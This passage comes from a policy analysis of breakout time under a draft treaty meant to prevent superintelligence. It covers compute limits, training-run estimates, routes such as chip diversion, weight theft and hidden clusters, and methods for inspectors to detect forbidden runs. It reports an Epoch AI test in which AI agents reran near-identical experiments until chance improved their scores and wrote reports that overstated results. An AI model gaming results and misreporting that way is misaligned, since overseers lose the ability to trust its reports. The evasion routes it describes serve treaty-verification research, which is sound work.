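That reassurance applies only to training a new model from scratch. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP, which the cluster would reach in 73 days at the same speed. Someone who started from a published model could then break that rule using chips that nobody monitors. The draft allows for lowering the chip limit, perhaps to 8 H100s, but this would only double the time to about five months.

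The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats breakout as an attempt to create such a system before anyone else can stop it. Since nobody could safely test whether a system has that ability, the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Similarly, nuclear inspectors treat the disappearance of a significant quantity of nuclear material as serious without having to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

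Scher and colleagues based their limits on the models of 2025, not on a target breakout time. They recognise the risk that, if countries keep their AI chips, a government that broke the treaty might succeed before others could intervene, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They accepted this risk so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to contain the risk.

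Fixed limits track the danger less closely than a target breakout time does, but they are easier to check. A government can dispute a forecast of breakout time far more easily than a count of chips. Finke describes the same trade-off in choosing the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, where conditions that reflect the risk more accurately are usually harder to verify.

The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either country could block approval of a cut that hurt it. This is also a problem for the September proposal, which depends on being able to lower the limit.

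### Could AI have a significant quantity?

Eight kilograms of plutonium means roughly the same thing in any country and any decade, but a fixed number of FLOP does not, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute required each year falls to a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, a training run of about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ after one year. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough, an amount the treaty lets anyone use for training without oversight. A cluster of 16 H100s could complete that run in a week.

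FLOP resemble the separative work units used in uranium enrichment, because both measure effort. But physics fixes how many separative work units it takes to make a bomb's worth of uranium from a given starting material, and a better centrifuge only supplies them faster. A better training algorithm reduces the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability, so an inspector who has measured a training run's FLOP perfectly may still not know how dangerous the resulting model is.

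One remedy is to limit effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then

E = C × 3ᵗ,

where C is the FLOP used and t is the number of years since the treaty began. To hold E at its original limit, the permitted C would have to fall by two-thirds every year. The difficulty is in measuring the 3. The gain may be larger for some tasks than for others, and the best methods may be company secrets. A single invention can also overtake a yearly adjustment. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

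The draft treaty tries to stop this drift by banning research that would make frontier AI more efficient. Its monitoring of medium-sized training runs would also give the technical body some idea of how fast algorithms were improving despite the ban. But monitors would see only declared runs, and a cheat with a better algorithm would have a strong reason not to declare the runs that used it.

Chips are a more stable thing to count, because they don't multiply, and a chip missing from one place must be somewhere else or broken. But they are more like centrifuges than uranium, since producing a model doesn't use them up. (The September proposal compares them to both.) Counting them shows how fast a country could work, but not how much work it has left. Model weights are more like uranium, because they are the product that makes the danger possible, but unlike uranium they are not conserved.

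Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input that governments can deny to others as they can deny enriched uranium. They see chips as the nearest candidate, but point to large-scale smuggling into China and expect the present concentration of suppliers to be temporary. The September proposal offers a more hopeful view of supply. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it produces about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. Centrifuge parts, by contrast, generally have Western, Russian and Chinese suppliers. This is a good argument for controlling future chips while the monopoly lasts, but such controls would do little about the millions of chips that companies already own.

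The closest workable equivalent would be a dated threshold for training compute, at or above which experts could not rule out a particular dangerous capability, given the best methods known that year. The threshold would have to expire unless the parties renewed it, because it would become too high as methods improved.

Setting the threshold would take political as well as technical judgment. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not on seismology, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments over compute, including over when better algorithms have made a threshold obsolete. A government that wanted to block an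 agreement could always point to another way to cheat.

### Mapping the routes

Acquisition path analysis avoids some of the problems of using a single unit. In AI, analysts would estimate the time and the chance of detection for each route separately, without first agreeing on how much compute is dangerous.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and asked which could have an AI counterpart. The agency's analysts compare what a state reports, what inspectors find, and what other sources show, such as news, trade data and tips from governments. A false declaration is harder to sustain when all three have to match.

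The slowest route is probably to build a new data centre. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale would take 12. Construction on that scale leaves traces in permits, shipping records and satellite images. Krawec thinks a public database of such material is the most feasible of the tools she discusses in detail, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. It would have gaps, though. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of them. The IAEA's evaluation schedule would also be too slow to copy unchanged, because the agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, and a cheat could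 finish a four-month building project between two evaluations.

A party that already has data centres can skip construction and redirect its chips from serving customers to forbidden training. The counterpart to the IAEA's lists of nuclear material is an inventory of the chips, servers and networking equipment at each site. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, since no international body has the power to demand it. Even a perfect inventory would not reveal the redirection, because the chips would not have moved, so inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

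Copying weights could be the fastest route. If a company lawfully holds a model that others are forbidden to have, a thief reaches the forbidden result as soon as they have a complete copy and chips to run it on. Daley writes that an agreement "provides information, not a warning" if a forbidden training run is discovered only after someone has trained and copied the model.

Fine-tuning is a separate route to breakout for anyone who already has a suitable model, and it combines easily with theft. Suppose someone copies the weights of a permitted model from a declared data centre, takes them to an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, and trains for 73 days until the model has a forbidden capability. Inspectors would have one good chance to detect this breakout, during the theft, which might show up in access logs. After that, the chip inventory would still be correct, and the cluster would be too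 small to need declaring. Satellites would be little help because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

If the parties cannot rely on that chance, they would have to make the route less dangerous by permitting only models that would remain safe after another 10²³ FLOP of training. That would put the limit on the starting model, much as the September proposal recommends. An estimate of breakout time that counted only the time needed to build data centres would be far too long.

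### Safeguards or arms control?

The comparison so far has been with IAEA safeguards, which check that a state without nuclear weapons is not secretly using its civilian industry to make them. The leading AI powers, by contrast, already have the chips, the researchers and the most capable models. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) complains that people who work on AI verification often confuse safeguards with arms control. In arms control, states that already have weapons agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Their methods range from the intrusive inspections of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests.

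The amount of cheating that matters differs between the two models. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union could each deploy 6,000 warheads. Fifty hidden warheads would have added less than 1 percent to either arsenal and probably changed little. In a country with no nuclear weapons, a single hidden bomb would matter a great deal. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment that separated the strategic significance of cheating from inspectors' ability to detect it, and also covered whether countermeasures would be ready in time.

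Arms control is the better guide for limits on a rival's lead. If AI becomes more valuable gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn believe, a training run slightly over the limit would bring only a slight advantage, and a good agreement could tolerate some undetected cheating. Breakout time would then measure how long a rival needs to gain an advantage that matters. Panda and McKeon also advise against planning around the worst case, which breakout estimates are normally based on.

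Superintelligence would be different because nobody has it, and Scher and colleagues regard even one such system as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, the United States and China resemble two states without the bomb, each with enough material and expertise to build one soon. The safeguards question of how long a country would need to build its first is then the right one. But enforcement through the UN Security Council would be weak because both countries have a veto, so each would have to rely mainly on putting pressure on the other.

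Daley suggests that instead of a limit, the leading powers might settle for declaring their large training runs in advance and letting each other monitor them, so that neither is taken by surprise. This might appeal to governments that intend to keep competing. It would appeal much less to a government that was ahead and thought a large enough lead could become permanent, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

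An agreement would probably need elements of both models, with the leading powers checking each other and the rest of the world accepting something like safeguards. Nuclear governance has the same division. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that states without nuclear weapons have long objected to a system in which the five permanent members of the Security Council keep theirs while denying them to others. A treaty run by Washington and Beijing could draw the same complaint.

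Other critics object more broadly to the nuclear comparison, which is popular enough that Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, could review 43 scholarly works that draw on it explicitly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, stresses that the heads of a few companies can decide on their own to release a model, and that the harm may come later, when other people misuse it. She quotes an essay by Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This is a serious problem for breakout time, which assumes an actor who decides to cheat and then needs time to succeed. A company might instead publish a model lawfully and only later learn what others can make it do.

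LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, because a government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot make an accurate declaration to anyone else. Krawec responds that most sceptics reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as a whole, when some of the agency's individual tools could still be useful. Breakout time, meaning how long a violation would take, could likewise be useful whether or not AI resembles uranium, but each route needs a separate estimate.

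## How long would a breakout by computing power take?

To train a forbidden model from scratch, a cheat needs enough chips working together, time for the training run, and time for the research and finishing work around it. The length of the run is the easiest part to calculate, and the run may also be the shortest stage for anyone who already has a large data centre.

### The training run

A run takes

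T = C / (N × s × u),

where C is the compute needed in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, while a thousand would need about eight years. Utilisation makes much less difference than the number of chips: 100,000 H100s would take 39 days at 30 percent and 23 days at 50 percent.

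*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, that site could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

Developers rarely publish the compute behind their best models, but in early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave a rough figure. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, in Chinese). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), suggests that the largest models probably used more, and takes 3 × 10²⁶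 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0.

| Compute needed | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 GB200s | 100,000 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) | 29 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 8 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a guess for the largest) | 24 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |

The three-hour figure is unrealistic because a model that small could not keep 100,000 chips busy. But even a run ten times slower would finish in little more than a day. At a large site, breakout time measured to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore close to zero, and no inspection schedule could be frequent enough to compensate. The parties would need to monitor continuously or measure breakout time to a result that takes longer to reach.

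The formula also depends on the number format. Chips usually work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, though Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A cheat who switched to 8-bit training could therefore finish a run of the same FLOP in about half the time or less. An agreement that limits FLOP has to specify the number format.

backslashN considers McCandlish's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, such as Plan A, whose supporters thought a secret project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That project would have 1.5 percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, or about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100, and all of them worked as one cluster, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten days.

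Both estimates could be right, because they have different end points. A secret project could match the models of 2026 long before it overtook rivals who hold the other 98.5 percent of the chips. Hidden chips would also probably be scattered over many sites. Nesov also replies that the implications depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If they need 10²⁷ FLOP or more, small hidden clusters are still far from providing it. But an agreement meant to stop anyone else from building a model as capable as today's best cannot count on a breakout taking a decade.

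### Switching chips or building a site

The fastest way to get chips is to use ones that are already running, which avoids buying or moving any hardware. In Gan's scenario, a leading laboratory spends 45 percent of its compute on serving customers. At a site with 100,000 GB200s, that would be 45,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days.

Taking all of those chips would cut off the customers, who would complain. A more careful cheat might take a tenth of them and accept a training run of eight and a half months. Serving customers more efficiently could also free up chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, a company whose customers wanted no more than they did a year earlier could serve them with 57 percent of the compute they needed then and use the rest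 for training. Demand has been growing, so the real slack is probably smaller.

Some inference chips are unsuitable for training. Chips that serve customers can work in small groups, while a training run needs thousands of them to exchange results constantly over a fast network. A fleet spread across many buildings might train slowly or not at all. It would do better at reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because much of that work is running the model.

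Switching would also be cheap for a government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, such a site would hold about 50,000 GB200s and could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, at a cost of about $150 million in lost sales. They describe 100 megawatts as too small for frontier training. That may be true for companies in a hurry, but inspectors could not safely ignore a site of that size.

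A party without spare chips has to build a data center. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures of four months for the fastest frontier site and 12 for the fastest planned gigawatt site, but typical projects are slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out the earlier work of finding land and getting permission to use it. The 147-megawatt first phase at Abilene took 13 months, while a smaller site in Mumbai took six years from the purchase of the land.

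These averages are a poor guide to a breakout, since much of the delay comes from permits, queues for a grid connection and shortages of electrical equipment. A determined government could waive the permits and move its project to the front of the queue, so it would probably come closer to the four-month record than to the 24-month average. A secret builder would find these delays harder to avoid, because it could not openly ask for a grid connection or order transformers in bulk.

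Much of the building work could also be lawful. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a party could build an ordinary data centre, connect the power, and break the agreement only when it installed the chips. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and had about 100,000 six months later. If chips arrived at a steady rate and each joined the training run at once, a cheating party would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 65 days, with about a third of the chips installed. Expanding a real run partway through is harder, but the party could still start training before the site was finished.

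The site doesn't have to be enormous either. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days needs about 11,600 GB200s and 23 megawatts. Those chips are equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, well under the 100,000 that *How to Catch a GPU* describes as difficult to hide.

Finke uses build times to set a notice period for leaving an agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to withdraw before it catches up, so he recommends four months' notice. This works only if the outsider has to build, because one that already had a suitable data centre could finish a training run before the members' notice expired.

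### Experiments, failed runs and finishing work

The full estimate needs three additions to the formula:

B = A + k × C / (N × s × u) + F.

A is the time needed to get the chips working on the project. The multiplier k covers experiments and failed runs, so k = 3 means the project uses three times the compute of the final run. F is the time for finishing work that extra chips cannot speed up, such as finding out why a model behaves badly and fixing it.

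Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, it learns to write code, solve problems and follow instructions. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figure already includes post-training, so adding post-training separately would count it twice. But the figure is for single models and leaves out the experiments that came before them.

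The value of k depends mostly on who is cheating. A company that has just trained a similar model knows the recipe, meaning which data and settings work, and might need little more than the final run. A newcomer would have to discover or steal the recipe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China will probably be able to steal it if American companies soon train an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Even without the model's weights, a stolen recipe could bring k close to 1.

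Outsiders can also misjudge how capable a company's models already are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on Anthropic's models, including, as 机器之心 noted, three unreleased ones from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, so an estimate of breakout time based on public models would have assumed too low a starting capability.

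Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute, which its embedded evaluators are to monitor. If other developers did the same, inspectors could estimate k from records instead of guessing.

Some experiments are too small for most monitoring schemes to catch. In a test described below, Epoch AI gave each AI agent 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. A cheat could do a lot of preparatory research through experiments this small.

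### Better methods reduce the compute needed

So far we have held C fixed, but better algorithms keep lowering it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, gives a working definition of effective compute that makes this gain measurable in principle. Under this definition, the gain is how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

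Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, waiting for better methods could shorten a slow project. A cheat with 1,000 H100s needs eight years for 10²⁶ FLOP. After a two-year wait, the same cheat could get the same result with a ninth of the compute, in a run of under 11 months. The whole project, including the wait, would take less than three years.

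More generally, if a run would take T₀ years today and the cheat waits w years before starting, the total is

w + T₀ / 3ʷ.

If T₀ is more than about 11 months, waiting shortens the total, which is smallest if the run starts when it would take 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. For a 12-day run at a large site, further progress makes almost no difference once the run has begun.

The cheat would gain this much only if better methods were published, stolen or discovered in secret. They would also have to work on a small cluster, and many don't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many innovations bring little benefit in small runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. A hidden project that could run only small experiments might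 reject such a method as useless, or adopt another that failed at full scale.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That is the price of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or developers build smaller models. Using 13 instead of 3 in the formula would therefore make covert training look much faster than the evidence supports.

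One alternative is to limit results instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. More efficient algorithms lower the loss directly, so the limit would not need adjusting each time someone found one. Inspectors with access could watch the loss fall during a run. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

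### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The trend of two-thirds a year comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI now speeds up that research, C will fall faster. Two studies from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how much AI helps.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

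The uncertainty is large. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

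The other study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved none of it. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't match the human method.

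*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and argues that most tests of AI research ability cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. METR's main estimate also covers well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on the less clearly defined parts of research.

The findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested models working alone, while METR studied a company where skilled people choose the problems and catch the mistakes. A breakout by a leading company would look more like what METR studied, so METR's result is the better guide there. A small hidden team would have fewer experts to check the work and fewer chips to run AI researchers on, and any chips it used for them would be unavailable for training.

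The difference matters most for slow projects. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the cheat with 1,000 H100s could finish in about 21 months instead of 35. With METR's lower figure, a 1.4-fold speedup, it would take about 27 months. METR measured general capability, not efficiency, so these numbers show only how sensitive the estimate is to the pace of progress.

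If the forbidden result is AI that automates AI research, the formula is less useful because nobody knows what C should be. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a leading company that secretly continued at full speed after a pause began could take from a few weeks to about a year to build one.

### Chips compared with centrifuges

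The calculation for enrichment has the same form, with separative work in place of FLOP and centrifuges in place of chips. Chips and centrifuges are both scarce and countable, and a party with ten times as many can finish roughly ten times as fast.

But a centrifuge can only enrich, while chips in ordinary commercial use can start forbidden training when someone loads different software. To make weapons-grade uranium at a plant designed for reactor fuel, a state may also have to rearrange the machines, and it needs uranium to feed them. Training data can be copied in advance. Governments could limit Iran's centrifuges without disrupting much else, but cutting the number of AI chips enough to give a long breakout time would take away services that many people use and pay for.

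AI also differs from uranium in how much partly finished work shortens a breakout. Enriching uranium to a few percent takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, whereas the head start from a lawful training run depends on how close it comes to the forbidden result. If the lawful run stops at 10²⁶ FLOP and the forbidden result needs 3 × 10²⁶, a cheat who can continue from the lawful model still has two-thirds of the work to do. If the forbidden result needs only 1.1 × 10²⁶, the cheat needs just a tenth more training, which would take little more than a day at Abilene.

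### Estimates for each route

The ranges below are for a model that takes 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with k between 1 and 3. They include one to four weeks for switching chips from other work and two to eight weeks for finishing the model. Both periods and the values of k are guesses.

| Route | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Switch 100,000 running GB200s to training | 1 to 6 months |
| Install 100,000 GB200s in a finished, powered building | 3 to 8 months |
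| Build a site for 100,000 GB200s from the start | 5 to 29 months |
| Train on a hidden cluster of 1,000 to 10,000 GB200s | 4 months to 4 years |

The upper figure for the hidden cluster assumes that the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year and that the cheater waits for the best time to start. If methods did not improve, the slowest case would take more than 28 years. The range also leaves out the time to collect the chips. If the agreement required owners to register chips, hiding them would already be a violation, so inspectors would have more time to find the project.

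Of the quantities that negotiators can set, the number of chips a party already has running matters most. With 10,000 GB200s instead of 100,000, the shortest time for switching rises from about one month to between four and five months. Negotiators can only estimate C, and a tenfold error, which would matter just as much, is quite possible for a capability that nobody has yet built.

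## How soon could inspectors detect a forbidden training run?

A party that switched 100,000 running GB200s to forbidden training could have a finished model in about a month. To leave time for a response, inspectors would have to notice within a week or two. At declared sites, they could probably do this with tools that engineers could build in the next few years, but not with today's tools. Satellite images would probably reveal a large hidden site within months, but a small one might run undetected for years.

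### Counting the chips

Inspectors first need an inventory of AI chips. Each owner would report the serial number and location of every chip to a central registry, and update the entry after selling or moving one. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and match a random sample against the registry. Between visits, cameras and jointly monitored gates would show whether any chips had left. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says computing power suits this kind of monitoring because it can be measured and only a few companies have much of it.

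Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a registry and on-site counts could each be ready in under a year, and monitored gates in under two years. Governments have accepted similar demands before. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

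With an inventory, inspectors would discover missing chips at the next count, or sooner if the cameras caught the removal. They would need other checks to detect forbidden training on chips that stayed in place.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

As with nuclear containers, inspectors would check a random sample. If d of a site's N chips are doing forbidden work and inspectors make n checks, their chance of finding at least one is

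1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ.

If d of N chips are misused, each check misses with probability 1 − d/N, and all n checks miss with probability (1 − d/N)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the chips are misused, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed is the same for 10,000 chips and for 10 million, because only the misused share matters.

A cheat could use a smaller share of the fleet's chips, but the run would then take longer. Each check would be less likely to hit one of those chips, but inspectors would have more days to check, and the two effects cancel out. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.16 million GB200-days. In a fleet of a million GB200s, about 2.6 random checks a day would give a 95 percent chance of catching the run before it ended, and 5.2 a day would give the same chance by the halfway point. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times smaller, so a 95 percent chance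 of catching it before it ended would require about 260 checks a day.

These numbers are surprisingly low, but they depend on several assumptions, including that the checks are independent and the inventory is complete. Chips working on the same run tend to be housed together, so 299 checks in one building reveal little about a company with twenty buildings. Inspectors also cannot select a chip that is missing from their list.

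The assumption most likely to fail is that checking forbidden training will always reveal the violation. If such a check reveals it only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. If it does so one time in ten, they need about 3,000. If forbidden training looks exactly like permitted work, inspectors can't detect it with any number of checks.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If 1 percent of checks on compliant chips wrongly raise an alarm, 299 checks at a compliant site have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one, so a single alarm is not credible evidence of a violation.

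This approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit. In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and developers keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that every snapshot matches a transcript. Tracking chips through the supply chain keeps the list they pick from complete.

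Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 90 percent probability, within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip samples a year. This would require 232 inspectors taking 1,000 samples each, which an international agency could afford. The deadline is a bigger problem, because by then the forbidden model would already exist and the violator may have finished testing and correcting it. The scheme works well for establishing what happened, because the snapshots remain on the chips, but inspectors would need to sample more often if an agreement relied on stopping the run.

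### What can a check reveal?

The simplest evidence is a log of what each chip did and for how long. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows that the chip-hours it cannot verify are too few for a violation. This is a demanding standard. A site with 100,000 GB200s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 28 million. To rule out one such run in a year, the operator would have to account for about 97 percent of the hours. A company with a million GB200s would have to account for 99.7 percent.

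A log can be false, so inspectors would pick some of the declared jobs at random and rerun them to see whether the results match. Developers would be reluctant to hand over their code and weights for this. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests using a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together, where neither can see the other's data. Before inspectors choose a job, the operator would publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data. The string reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if the data changed, so the operator could not later substitute a more innocent version.

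The commitments could come from the chips themselves or from separate devices. With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, and inspectors can check the signature remotely. Some leading AI chips already have such features. But the statement is only as trustworthy as the protection of the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a capable government with physical access to them. Inspectors also cannot examine every part of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

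Separate devices avoid some of this mistrust because they can be simpler and both sides can help make them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network cables record traffic between chips, and inspectors check random samples of the records in isolated facilities. The records would show whether chips were training or serving customers, and which models they were running.

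Electrical measurements could be much faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a sensor on the current feeding a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, detected hidden training after a median of 3.0 seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 sensors each raised one that often, the site would have about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

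The sensor also needs a reference recording of permitted work to compare against. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while recording its electrical signature, then relying on the signature alone. Three seconds is only the time to a first alarm. A credible finding would probably take days, because someone would have to rule out a faulty sensor or a harmless change in the work.

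Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by requiring an operator to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The chips could still answer customers' text questions but could not exchange results fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if an agreement is needed soon, because it uses existing technology and requires no access to code. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment, which are much easier to examine than software. The drawbacks are that the slow connections might rule out services that use images or video, and that new training methods might need less communication.

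### How long would the tools take to build?

The estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, except for the one for network devices, which is from the Oxford report.

| Tool | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Chip registry and on-site counts | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates and perimeters | Under 2 years |
| Recognising types of work from power and network measurements | Under 2 years |
| Verification devices in the network | Several months at best |
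| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers | 2 to 4 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years, including replacement of old chips |

The estimate of several months is optimistic, and the Oxford report itself says the cost and difficulty of installing such devices at scale are still unclear. According to the report, rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions, such as that algorithms improve rapidly and that splitting a training run among many sites loses little efficiency.

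That was in July 2025, and the serious effort has hardly begun. In December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026) described the tools as still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is easy to verify because idle chips draw almost no power, but it would also cut off everyone who uses AI.

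The tools inspectors need depend on what the agreement forbids. For a complete pause on training, they only have to establish that chips are running permitted models, which is called inference-only verification. A ceiling on training is harder to check because some training is lawful and inspectors have to add up how much compute each run has used. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into the easier problem, since solving only that one would leave governments unable to verify an agreement that allowed some training. Plan A would start with inference-only checks and add verified training later.

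### Publishing how companies use their chips

A less ambitious system could start sooner. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs something like this, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

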